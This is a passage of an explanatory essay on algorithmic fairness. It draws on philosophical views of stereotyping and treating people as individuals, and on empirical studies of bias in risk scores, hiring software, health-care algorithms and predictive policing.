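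Schauer's objection doesn't show that we should act on every accurate generalization. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* cites him for the point that fairness sometimes means ignoring real differences. Airports, for example, screen everyone's bags, although some passengers are much less likely than others to be carrying anything forbidden.

Two philosophers have tried to repair the principle. The first, Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, holds that we treat someone as an individual if we take account of all the relevant information reasonably available to us, "statistical or non-statistical". The woman failed this test on the real evening because she ignored Franklin's suit, which was in plain view. She also fails it in the altered case if asking him counts as a reasonable way to get information.

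This version allows group statistics and sometimes requires them. An employer who followed it would use Phelps's formula, including the group average, whenever the test was imperfect. This version therefore comes close to the accuracy view, and a program with hundreds of inputs might satisfy it better than a hurried judge.

Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, also allows generalizations, but bases the duty on respect for autonomy, a person's capacity to shape their own life. As Beeghly reports it, Eidelson's account has two conditions. First, we must give reasonable weight to relevant and reasonably available evidence of how someone has used that capacity. Second, when we judge a person's choices, we must not belittle their ability to make them. Beeghly illustrates the second condition with a guest at a party who expects a woman to pick up a baby. The guest would violate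 it by thinking that biology forces women to love babies, but not by thinking only that women often like babies, because that allows that she could do otherwise.

Eidelson's version has a more distinctive implication for anyone designing a program. Suppose an applicant from a town with poor schools has spent three years teaching herself to program. A model trained to minimise log loss gives both facts whatever weights best fit the data. On Eidelson's view, the three years deserve special consideration because they show what she has done with her life.

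Beeghly thinks these versions avoid absurdity but count too little as wrong. She imagines a man on a bus who passes gay protesters outside a Philadelphia lunch counter in 1965 and silently thinks of them as degenerates. He grew up in a closed sect, has never had access to better information and can't get off the bus to talk to them. He may have used all the information reasonably available to him, and he may think that the protesters freely chose to live as they do. So he could satisfy both Lippert-Rasmussen's definition and Eidelson's, even though his thought is plainly objectionable.

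She also doubts that Lippert-Rasmussen's definition explains why the duty exists. Somebody who forms an opinion about a cup without using all the available information fails to treat it as an individual, but does nothing immoral. To explain why people are different, we need a further value such as respect, which Eidelson builds into his account.

The case of the man on the bus is a problem only for the view that all wrongful stereotyping is a failure to treat people as individuals. Beeghly acknowledges that neither Eidelson nor Lippert-Rasmussen holds that view. Their principles can still explain some cases, including the real incident at the Cosmos Club, where a look at Franklin's clothes would have prevented the mistake.

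### Stereotypes that are true

Beeghly, in *What's Wrong with Stereotypes?*, also argues against another common explanation of what is wrong with stereotypes, that they are false. A stereotype is rarely a claim that everyone in a group is the same. "Women are empathetic" doesn't include "all" or "most" and allows for exceptions, so it can be true in a society that raises girls to be more attentive to other people's feelings.

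Beeghly also thinks the idea that stereotypes must be false can do harm. In *Nguyen v. INS* (2001), the US Supreme Court upheld a law that made it harder for unmarried fathers than for unmarried mothers to pass on citizenship to children born abroad. Justice Kennedy denied that the law relied on a stereotype, reasoning that mothers really did have a better opportunity to bond with their children. Justice O'Connor replied in dissent that a stereotype may be true of most people and still be an impermissible basis for a law. If only false generalizations count as stereotypes, anyone with supporting statistics can rebut a charge of stereotyping.

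Psychologists disagree bitterly about how often stereotypes are true. One side treats them as errors that lead to prejudice. The other side, whose best-known member is Lee Jussim, compares what people say they believe about groups with census figures, test scores or crime statistics. Jussim concludes that these beliefs are often moderately to highly accurate, though less so for political groups.

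The method resembles Caliskan and colleagues' comparison of word embeddings with labour statistics and has a similar limitation. It can show that people know how common something is in a group, but not that they understand why. The philosopher Sally Haslanger argues that someone who says "women are submissive" usually implies that women are submissive by nature, which is false even in a society where women do defer to men. Beeghly replies that many people explain such differences by upbringing, so we can't assume that everyone who uses a stereotype has the wrong explanation in mind. Jussim makes a similar point, but accepts that his evidence doesn't show that people explain the differences correctly.

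Stegenga (2024), in *The Natural Probability Theory of Stereotypes*, describes how a true observation can turn into a false belief when people exaggerate how common a trait is. In an experiment he cites, people who read that "lorches", an invented kind of animal, have purple feathers assumed that most lorches do. But people who learned that only a small proportion have purple feathers still accepted the sentence as true. People can therefore make a general claim based on a few cases, and their listeners can take it to describe the majority.

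The other mistake is to treat a trait as part of a group's nature. People who read that "Zarpies", an invented group, hate ice cream were more likely to see the dislike as part of Zarpies' nature than people who read that one Zarpie hates it. Stegenga therefore thinks neither side of the psychologists' dispute is wholly right. Stereotypes can match the statistics, but that isn't enough to show what a group is really like.

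The statement "the Black men here are mostly attendants" was true at the Cosmos Club because of whom the club had admitted and hired. Anyone who took it as a fact about Black men would be making Stegenga's second mistake. But the woman could have avoided both mistakes, knowing the exact percentage of Black men there who were attendants and the club's history, and still have handed Franklin her ticket.

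### How the stakes raise the evidence needed

The fault may lie in the belief itself. Rima Basu and Mark Schroeder argue that we can wrong people by what we believe about them, even if we never say it or act on it. Part of their argument, as *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* (2023) reports, is that we owe someone an apology only if we have wronged them, and we sometimes seem to owe one for a belief. Beeghly, in *Stereotyping as Discrimination*, similarly argues that a silent thought can be a form of discrimination. She mentions an employer who expects a young woman to have a baby within ten years but says nothing and hires her. This case is hard for the view because the woman gets the job and never learns what the employer thought.

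Basu and Schroeder argue that a belief can fit the evidence and still be at fault. They appeal to moral encroachment, the claim that the moral stakes of being wrong about someone affect how much evidence a belief needs. We demand more evidence that a dish contains no nuts when the guest has an allergy. In the same way, a 96% probability might be enough to believe that a parcel has arrived but too little to believe that Franklin is an attendant. The woman's belief would then be unjustified by the standards for beliefs, as well as rude.

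Sarah Moss adds in *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018) that evidence about a group has to allow for the fact that a person may choose to act differently from the rest of it. A doctor doesn't have to allow for this when estimating whether a tumour is cancerous from other tumours of the same size and shape. Basu and Moss are more sceptical of demographic statistics than Bolinger, who thinks such statistics can sometimes justify assigning a high probability to a claim about a person.

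Bolinger's own argument is about when we may accept a claim. To accept a claim, in her sense, is to take it for granted, which means ignoring the possibility that it is false, paying less attention to new evidence and acting as if it were certain. Everyone has to accept many uncertain things to get through the day, such as that the grocery store hasn't burned down. Bolinger thinks we may accept a claim on statistical evidence only if the remaining doubt makes no difference to what we ought to do, given the consequences of a mistake.

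A simplified calculation shows how this works. Let *p* be the probability that Franklin is an attendant, *g* the benefit of getting the coat a little sooner if he is, and *c* the harm of treating him as one if he isn't. Handing him the ticket is better than checking first only if

$$p\,g>(1-p)\,c \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad \frac{c}{g}<\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With *p* at 0.96, the right-hand side is 24. She may go ahead if the insult is ten times as bad as a short wait, but she should check first if it is thirty times as bad. If it is two hundred times as bad, she would need to be more than 99.5% sure to go ahead without checking.

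Bolinger thinks we may accept a claim on evidence that would be hard to explain if the claim were false, such as a witness's word, as well as on a higher percentage. A group statistic is never evidence of this kind. Where there are 48 Black attendants and two Black members, for example, it would need no special explanation if a Black person turned out to be a member.

### Mistakes that fall on the same people

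Bolinger agrees that being mistaken for an attendant once may be trivial, but she argues that the same people suffer this mistake again and again. This is her answer to the objection that the mistake is a minor embarrassment, worth perhaps ten short waits.

Suppose that on the invented evening, 25 guests each rely on an accurate statistic and hand a ticket to one of the club's 50 Black men, picked at random. On average, 24 guests will be right and one will mistake a Black member for an attendant. Since there are only two Black members, each can expect this to happen 25 times in fifty visits. It never happens to white members, because none of the guests take white men for attendants.

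Bolinger argues that a small affront restricts people's lives when it is repeated. Those affected lose chances to show authority and status, which they may need to advance, and some will change how they dress or where they go to avoid the mistake. A guest who knows that many others make the same assumption therefore has a stronger reason not to make it. Bolinger compares such guests to the thousand torturers in an example by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Each torturer makes no perceptible difference to any victim's pain, but together they cause agony.

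On this argument, the wrongness of one guest's assumption depends on what other people do. This explains why it hardly matters if a shopper mistakes someone in a red shirt for a shop assistant. The person wearing the shirt can change it, and few other people will make the same mistake. In a similar example from Bolinger, Franklin wears a staff uniform to a Halloween party. If a guest there hands him a ticket, he has little to complain about, because he chose to dress like a member of staff.

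Her account also permits some assumptions based on race. Suppose a guest who knows that all the staff wear nameplates sees Franklin across the room, assumes he is on the staff, and walks over to ask for a drink. If Franklin has no nameplate, the guest will notice before speaking to him and will at worst have wasted a walk. The same assumption on the same evidence is acceptable here because the guest will discover a mistake before it can hurt anyone.

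### The objection that this means ignoring evidence

Critics of moral encroachment say that it requires people to ignore what they know. How bad it would be to insult Franklin has no bearing on whether he is an attendant. If someone offered the woman a thousand dollars to believe that he was a member, she would have a motive to believe it but no evidence, and moral motives seem no different in this respect.

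Bolinger agrees about the thousand dollars. She counts only the bad consequences of acting on the claim if it is false, because accepting a claim is partly a decision to stop considering that possibility. She also separates acceptance from credence, which is how probable someone thinks a claim is. The woman can have a credence of 96% that Franklin is an attendant and still not accept it. This doesn't require her to ignore any evidence. She knows the odds, but she also remembers that he may be a member and politely asks whether he works there.

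This is a good reply when checking is easy. It helps less when someone has to decide at once and can learn nothing more. A court that must detain or release a defendant today can keep an open mind about the risk, but it still has to act on its best estimate. Bolinger's argument mainly affects how much harm the court should attribute to a mistake. If mistaken detentions accumulate in one group, each does more harm, and the court should require a higher risk before detaining someone from that group. Corbett-Davies and Goel already allow for separate cutoffs where a mistake harms one group more, so the two views are closer on such decisions than they first appear.

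### From beliefs to risk scores

A program that outputs a probability seems to do what Bolinger recommends, since it gives a credence and leaves the question open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a risk score of 70% can be accurate even if the person who gets it never reoffends. Something like acceptance happens later, for instance when hiring software discards every application below a cutoff and nobody reviews them. Bolinger's standard therefore applies more naturally to the cutoff, and to what people do to catch mistakes, than to the score.

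*Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* raises the possibility that an AI system's output could wrong someone directly, as a human belief might. Its two authors suspect that the answer depends on what kind of agency the system has. A Montreal AI Ethics Institute summary of the paper discusses Brisha Borden, a young Black woman whom COMPAS rated as high risk. ProPublica found that she had no new charges two years later. According to the summary, it is intuitive that the prediction wronged her whether or not a judge acted on it. But that intuition is hard to separate from what people did in building, selling and using the program. It is much less clear that she would have a complaint if a computer had calculated her score and erased it before anyone saw it.

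Gabbrielle Johnson, in *Algorithmic Bias*, argues that a program doesn't need to hold a belief for its bias to be comparable to human bias. Johnson explains this with a method called nearest neighbours, which we can apply to the club. A camera system there could label people as members or staff so that guests can find help. It would compare each new picture with pictures already labelled, find the five most similar, and give the new picture the label that most of them have. If four of the five pictures most like Franklin's show attendants, the system labels him as staff. The link between race and job exists only in how the old pictures are distributed, not in the code.

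Johnson thinks human minds may sometimes work this way too. Someone may sincerely deny that old people are bad with computers, yet step in to help an elderly colleague join a video call because she resembles people who needed help before. So the absence of a stored stereotype doesn't show that a person or program is free of bias.

Removing skin colour from the club's system would not fix the problem either, because the system could use proxies, as the bank's model did. Johnson calls this the Proxy Problem and argues that it also affects people. A colleague who never thinks about age might assume that people who trust Fox News, whose viewers are mostly older, need help with computers.

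Proxies also make it harder to distinguish judging people by what they have done from judging them by their group. Johnson's example is a philosophy department that hides applicants' names and looks at their publications. Women make up about 25% of philosophy faculty but write 14–16% of published papers, so relying on publications will tend to favour men. But publications are also good evidence of how someone has used their abilities, and Eidelson would want the department to consider how applicants have used theirs. Johnson concludes that the problem has no purely algorithmic solution.

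Bolinger, now writing as Renée Jorgensen, has developed a test for programs used by police and courts. Jorgensen (2021), in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, interprets the right to treatment as an individual as a right to a fair share of the law's benefits and burdens. On this view, crimes committed by some members of a group do not justify imposing extra costs on the others. Jorgensen allows statistical prediction in principle but sets three conditions for each input:

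- People must be able to control it.
- They must be able to find out that the program uses it.
- Any extra burden they can't avoid must bring larger benefits to the same people.

Jorgensen also thinks a probability can justify harming someone only if it is resilient, meaning that new information is unlikely to change it much. The 96% figure for Franklin is not resilient, because it would drop sharply if another member greeted him by name.

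The three conditions rule out most current uses of prediction in bail decisions and street policing, because inputs such as unemployment, poor schooling and unstable housing are largely outside people's control. Jorgensen thinks prediction might still be acceptable against white-collar crime. One objection is that people who know the inputs will change their behaviour to avoid a high score. Jorgensen replies that this does no harm when an input is closely tied to the crime, such as buying large amounts of a fertiliser used in bombs, because people who avoid buying it also become less dangerous.

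The condition about control has serious drawbacks. It excludes age, one of the two inputs in Dressel and Farid's simple model. It also excludes sex, so Wisconsin could no longer use separate tools for men and women. Courts there would then probably detain some low-risk women because of crimes that men had committed.

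## The case for judging the whole decision process

Jorgensen's conditions concern the information that goes into a program, and the statistical tests concern the scores that come out. Narayanan argues that looking for fairness in either place is the category error in his essay's title, because only a whole decision process can be fair or unfair. In his view, that process includes the officials who read the scores, the rules they work under and what people can do when the result is wrong.

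Removing the racial gap from COMPAS would not settle whether courts may jail people for what they might do. Some scholars object that such detention fails to respect people as responsible agents, who can decide not to commit a crime. Others object that defendants can't challenge a score they don't understand, or that jailing many people from one neighbourhood harms the people who remain there. Narayanan doesn't say which objections succeed, but he argues that none of them depends on a difference between races and that they were mostly left out of the debate over COMPAS. He thinks comparisons between groups came to dominate partly because statisticians could solve the problem without studying courts, and partly because companies found such comparisons less threatening than calls for deeper reform.

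*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, puts the question of whether to use a system at all before any question about how it treats different groups. If people fear that a government will use face recognition to oppress them, making the software equally accurate for every race does not address that fear.

Defenders of accuracy have a partial reply, since Corbett-Davies and Goel's cutoff already depends on how much harm detention does, but someone has to estimate that harm. Narayanan describes a survey in which the legal scholars Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. Respondents thought even a short time in jail was very bad, which implies an extremely high cutoff. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing tool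 can identify defendants dangerous enough to detain. Narayanan accepts that other methods might give different answers. But if the survey is roughly right, a court could use a calibrated score with one cutoff for everyone and still have no good reason to detain anyone based on that score.

The effect of a score also depends on who uses it. After Kentucky introduced risk scores for bail decisions, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. Stevenson traced the difference to how judges responded to the scores, which an audit of the scores alone would have missed. Judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient than judges in racially mixed urban areas, while within any one county both races benefited about equally.

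### Hiring tools that may not work

Narayanan complains that vendors of hiring software allow audits for bias but not for whether the software predicts good work. His argument goes beyond the accuracy view, though this complaint might seem to support it. Some products score applicants on games, such as one that measures how long they wait before popping a virtual balloon. Like the program that rewarded bookshelves, these products could pass a bias audit without predicting who will do the job well.

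People would still have reason to object. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a coach who picks a track team by the colour of the runners' shoes. The coach may apply the rule consistently, but shoe colour has nothing to do with running. They argue that an employer or lender owes people a better reason when so much depends on the decision.

Narayanan adds that it is demeaning to perform for a machine and guess what it will score highly. This happens mostly to people applying for jobs in shops and call centres, and rarely to the psychologists and engineers who build the tools. The burden therefore falls on people with low incomes, but the usual measures of fairness can't detect this because they are applied to one system at a time.

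He suspects that employers buy these products because ordinary interviews don't work well either, so they lose little and save money. If so, making the software fair only repairs something that hides a worse problem, which he calls "a bandage for a bandage". He concedes that it is hard to test whether such repairs delay deeper reform or are merely ineffective.

### Decisions that people can't appeal

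Narayanan thinks the main fault in another group of cases was that people had no way to correct a mistake. Governments have used automated systems to accuse people of welfare fraud, often based on flawed data and with no chance to appeal. In the Netherlands, a scandal over one such system led the government to resign in 2021.

Barocas and colleagues explain why automation makes this more likely. Decisions about loans, jobs and benefits have usually been made by bureaucracies, which have rules, records and complaints procedures because officials make mistakes. Software that takes over the decisions often leaves out these procedures. A borrower can tell a loan officer that a credit file contains an error, but an online form may have nowhere to report it. In one system that decided who should get a state-funded carer, an assessor recorded that an amputee had no foot problems, which was literally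 true, but the form had no place to explain why.

Appeals need paid staff to hear them, and saving on staff is a main reason for buying the software. Narayanan has repeatedly seen vendors advertise full automation and then, when errors appear, point to fine print requiring a human to make every final decision. He admits that the right balance between savings and protections is unclear.

An appeal also helps someone less if their record is accurate. Amy, the abuse victim in Hellman's example, has no error to correct in her insurance file. She would need a way to dispute the insurer's rule, which is a question of policy.

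### Choosing how much to correct

In 2016 Amazon used data to decide which neighbourhoods would get free same-day delivery, and said it based the decision on cost and efficiency. Journalists found that white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in a neighbourhood that qualified. Narayanan guesses that the system had picked up a real pattern, in which past discrimination had shaped where people live, what they earn and how they shop. He considers the result unjust because it prolongs those inequalities. But he doubts that Amazon can use any measure of fairness to determine how much of the gap to close, or how far a retailer is responsible for closing it, because people can define fairness to fit almost any answer.

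Software makes such choices harder to postpone. Officials can weigh one policy against another without ever ranking their goals in general, but someone has to set a program's goal in advance, and if nobody else does, the programmers will. Narayanan gives the example of organ transplants, where he says algorithms have put saving the most lives, or years of life, above other considerations, such as which patients deserve an organ more. Hardly anyone outside the field seems to have noticed or debated the change.

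He wants the public to settle these questions through democratic politics, and he criticises researchers who present a choice of values as a technical correction. But by his own account, redistribution is unpopular in the United States, so people in the neighbourhoods that Amazon left out could wait a long time for a majority to support them. Discrimination law exists partly to protect people who can't count on majority support.

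### Restraint or support

*Bias In, Bias Out* (Mayson, 2019) compares prediction to a mirror that reflects the past. If police have arrested Black people more often than white people, an accurate program will predict more arrests of Black people. A judge relying on experience will do much the same. Mayson therefore expects little from the usual remedies. Removing inputs that correlate with race makes the program less accurate, and adjusting its results makes them misrepresent the pattern of arrests. Going back to judges' instincts only makes the inequality harder to see.

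She uses data on young offenders to show that equal error rates guarantee little. Of every 1,000 Black juveniles, 140 had a new arrest for violent crime, compared with 40 of every 1,000 white ones. If a program wrongly flags 10% of the juveniles in each group who have no such arrest and misses 80% of those who do, it makes 128 mistakes per 1,000 white juveniles and 198 per 1,000 Black ones. The whole difference comes from violent offences that the program failed to predict. Black communities would bear most of the harm, as in Corbett-Davies and Goel's argument against equal false positive rates.

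Mayson cares more about what a court does with the estimate. She separates risk from blame, which is a judgment about what someone has freely chosen to do. The state may punish only people who deserve blame. Risk is an estimate of what will happen if nothing changes, and it may be high because of poverty that the person didn't choose. In her view, the state should respond to risk with whatever prevents the most harm at the least cost, which could mean housing or drug treatment instead of a cell for someone with the same score. If high scores brought help, there would be little reason to object to a high false positive rate, as in Long's example of the court that pays defendants.

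Her main example is STAR, a federal court scheme in eastern Pennsylvania. It accepts people leaving prison only if a risk assessment rates them at medium-to-high risk of violent crime. The judges ask participants what they need, and a team helps them find work or housing, clear old arrests from their records or recover a suspended driving licence. Over eleven years, 15% of participants were arrested again or lost their parole, compared with 35.8% of similar people outside the scheme. Some of this gap may reflect who took part, since people willing to report regularly to a judge may have been less likely to reoffend anyway.

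Mayson, who once volunteered with the scheme, accepts that a few people are too dangerous for this approach and that there is little evidence on what lowers any one person's risk. She also warns that when police forces have tried to combine help with threats of punishment, they have tended to neglect the help. A court that wants to help also needs to know who would benefit, which a risk score can't show. Narayanan imagines two students who are likely to drop out of college, one because the work is too hard and the other to start a company. Extra tutoring would help only the first.

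Mayson largely agrees with Corbett-Davies and Goel on the design of the program itself. She wants calibrated scores and a single cutoff, because a court can't direct help well with a distorted estimate.

### One vendor and 156 employers

The main evidence for looking beyond a single program comes from hiring. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained records from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for other firms. The records cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

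Applicants played 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as trust, planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role being filled from those of random people in its database. The score therefore measured how closely an applicant resembled the current staff. Pymetrics recommended applicants who scored above 0.5. On average 58% did, and the rest probably had little chance, since the average position attracted 2,404 applications. The company also tried to remove bias from each model.

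Bommasani and colleagues checked the recommendations with the four-fifths test, which comes from guidelines that American agencies issued in 1978. It compares a group's selection rate, here the share of its applicants who got a recommendation, with the rate of the most successful group:

$$\text{impact ratio}=\frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most successful group}}$$

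A ratio below 0.8 indicates adverse impact if the gap is also too large to put down to chance. To check this, the researchers calculated

$$z=\frac{s_1-s_2}{\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the higher and lower selection rates, $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of applicants, and $\hat p$ is the selection rate for both groups together. They required *z* to be at least 1.96. If the true rates were equal, a gap that large in either direction would occur about one time in twenty.

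Suppose an employer selects 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black ones, a ratio of 0.75. With 200 applicants in each group, *z* is 3.0 and the test finds adverse impact. With 20 in each group, *z* is 0.95 and the test doesn't, because chance could easily explain a difference of three people.

Pymetrics passed when all positions were pooled. Its models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants, so the Black rate was 90% of the white rate. The company's own researchers had reported a similar result. But the guidelines apply to each job separately, and the result was different when each position was tested on its own.

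| | Black | Asian | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions with enough data on race | 772 | 883 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) | 6 (0.8%) | 4 (0.5%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% | 1.6% | 0.8% |

Among hundreds of positions, a few will fail by chance, and these counts correct for that. Without the correction, 17.6% of positions show adverse impact on Black applicants. If Black and Asian applicants to the positions in the table had been recommended at the rate of the most successful group, about 41,000 more of their applications would have gone forward.

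Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, illustrates the effect of pooling positions with a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, so the two patterns cancel in the combined figures. In these data, dilution by positions with little or no disparity probably matters more, since hardly any positions had an adverse impact on white applicants. For example, suppose ten positions each have 100 Black and 100 white applicants. If a tool selects 58% of both groups for nine positions, but 60% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants for the tenth, the ratio of the Black selection rate to the white one is 0.5 for the tenth position but 0.95 for all ten combined.

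### Rejection by every employer

An audit of one position can't measure an applicant's chances across all the employers they apply to. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of its applicants, the average rate, the figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful comparison, using each position's own rejection rate, and also found more people rejected everywhere than independent decisions would produce. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, compared with nearly 36,000 who applied to four, so the 4% is a small group.

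An obvious explanation is that the employers shared a vendor. The vendor kept each applicant's game results and reused them for up to 330 days, so one poor performance could count against an applicant at every employer. Forty-two of the vendor's models served more than one employer, and someone who applied to two employers using the same model could get the same score twice.

To see whether applying more widely would help, the researchers had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 models. Every applicant got at least 52 recommendations. But people don't apply for every job. When the simulation limited applicants to positions connected with those they had actually chosen, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%. Ten would have been enough if the decisions had been independent.

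Some overlap would occur without a shared vendor, because employers who judge well tend to reject the same weak candidates. For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues analysed an earlier experiment in which Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms. The number of applicants rejected everywhere was about what independent decisions would produce. But Kline and colleagues had designed the résumés to be equally appealing, so there were no weak candidates. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the overlap at pymetrics came from the shared vendor rather than from real differences between applicants.

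The study has other limits. Only about 40% of applicants reported their race, the data end in 2022, and other vendors' tools may behave differently. The researchers also don't know what employers did with the recommendations. Most importantly for the dispute over accurate patterns, they had no data on how well anyone did the job, so they couldn't tell whether the racial gaps reflect real differences in suitability or whether the games have nothing to do with the work.

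### What statistical audits contribute

Defenders of statistical audits can reply that an audit was needed to find all this. A rejected applicant sees only a rejection, and a recruiter at one firm can't see what happens at the others. The earlier audit of pymetrics failed because it pooled jobs at different employers, and a better statistical test found what it had missed. Mayson likewise wants researchers to use prediction programs to diagnose where racial differences arise and why.

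Narayanan accepts much of this. He credits the campaign for fair algorithms with creating public pressure that has made some companies and police forces change their systems. British police, for example, altered a risk tool after concerns that it flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods. But he objects to treating a good audit result as proof that the decision process is just.

The four-fifths test can even lead employers to the question he most wants them to answer. Under the 1978 guidelines, an employer whose selection method has an adverse impact must carry out a study to show that the method relates to the job, as a legal commentary on Mondaq explains. But in June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of employment law. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces that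 law, plans to rescind them, and the National Law Review reports a target effective date of January 2027.

Anyone who wants to audit a whole hiring process also needs the records, which vendors rarely share. Bommasani and colleagues could compare employers only because pymetrics agreed to give them its data, and they worry that their findings will make other companies less willing to share theirs.

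## Whether the records match the world

Defenders of accuracy want a model's predictions to match the world, but developers can usually check them only against records. A label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. Many labels are proxies for something nobody measured directly. For example, an arrest stands in for a crime, and a manager's rating for good work. If the proxy is poor, a pattern can be accurate about the records but wrong about the people in them.

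### Two districts with the same offence rate

Suppose 10% of residents in each of two districts commit an offence in a given year. The police patrol the first district heavily and record 40% of its offenders. They record 20% of offenders in the second.

| | First district | Second district |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Residents who offend | 100 | 100 |
| Offenders whom the police record | 40 | 20 |
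| Offence rate in the records | 4% | 2% |

A model trained on these records will give residents of the first district a risk of 4% and residents of the second a risk of 2%. These predictions are perfectly calibrated to the records, so they are right as forecasts of how many cases the police will have to process. But as estimates of who offends, they are too low for everyone, and they make the first district look twice as dangerous as the second.

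Ordinary testing won't reveal the mistake, because developers test a model on records they kept out of its training, and the same police wrote those records. Extra information can make matters worse. Without the district, the model would predict 3% for everyone, which at least treats the two districts alike. Adding the district lowers the log loss, measured against the records, from 0.1347 to 0.1330. A developer would count that as an improvement, although the model has learned only where the police record more.

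Comparisons of error rates have the same weakness, since some of the defendants ProPublica counted as false positives may have committed crimes that the police never recorded. Bad records are therefore no reason to prefer one side's statistic over the other's.

### Health costs as a measure of health

The best-documented case of a bad label comes from American health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial program that selects patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically, and doctors considered others above the 55th percentile. The researchers obtained the scores, insurance claims and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

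The program was supposed to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it was trained to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. In the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But at the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Measurements such as blood pressure and blood sugar also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

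The two results are consistent because hospitals and insurers spent about $1,800 a year less on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poorer patients' difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in doctors and discrimination. The program did not use race as an input, but a model that predicts costs correctly will underestimate how ill Black patients are, whatever the reason for the lower spending.

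To measure the effect, the researchers simulated a correction. They replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally ill. The share of Black patients in the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The second figure is a benchmark that a new program would not reach, because the simulation used each patient's actual illnesses, which nobody could know a year ahead.

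In a second experiment, which gives a more realistic figure, the researchers trained new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up. The model trained on chronic conditions was worse at finding expensive patients (its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model) but better at finding sick ones (14.8% of active chronic conditions, compared with 10.5%).

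The company that made the program repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health with cost. Black patients had more chronic conditions than white patients with the same score, and the new label cut this gap by 84%.

Defenders of accuracy can say that the program was unfair because it predicted the wrong thing, and that a better label removed most of the problem without any adjustment for race. Their critics can point to *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, which argues that a conventional validity test would have endorsed cost as a reliable measure. Both sides agree that the label should change. Hellman, too, wants better measurement where injustice has made data inaccurate.

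The groups still differ under the better label. Black patients in the study averaged 1.9 active chronic illnesses and white patients 1.2, and past injustice may explain part of that difference. A model that captured the difference accurately would send more help to Black patients, and Hellman would not object to that.

### Crimes the police never record

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac compared police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, with estimates of drug use there. Because nobody has a complete list of a city's drug users, they built a simulated population that matched Oakland's demographics and combined it with a national health survey that asks people about their drug use. By this estimate, drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but arrests were concentrated in two mostly non-white, low-income areas, which had about 200 times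 as many arrests as the areas outside them.

They then ran the police records through an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold crime-prediction software to police forces, and noted which places it would have flagged on each day of 2011. Police who followed its predictions would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the survey implied that both groups used drugs at roughly the same rate.

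PredPol has said that it does not use drug offences or arrests to make its predictions, and The Markup (2021) points out that the study did not involve any of the company's actual predictions. The study therefore doesn't show how the commercial product treated Oakland, and is better evidence about the records. The survey also has faults. Some people hide their drug use, national figures may miss local differences, and the survey counts users, while police records may include dealers. But these faults are unlikely to account for a ratio of 200 to 1.

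PredPol and other vendors say they rely on crimes that victims report, which depend less on where officers patrol. But victims report crimes more often in some places than in others. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, used a survey of about 10,000 people in Bogotá, Colombia. In the district of Usaquén, 18% of residents had been victims of a crime in the first half of 2014, and 13% of those victims had reported it. In Usme, only 9% had been victims, but 33% of them had reported it. Multiplying the two rates shows that about 2.3% of all residents in Usaquén and 3.0% in Usme had reported a crime, so Usaquén would look safer in the police records even though its residents were twice as likely to have been victims.

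Akpinar and colleagues simulated several years of crime at these rates and trained a model similar to PredPol's on the reported crimes alone. It predicted only about a fifth of the true number of crime hot spots in Usaquén. In Kennedy, a district where 28% of victims report the crime, it predicted 26% too many hot spots.

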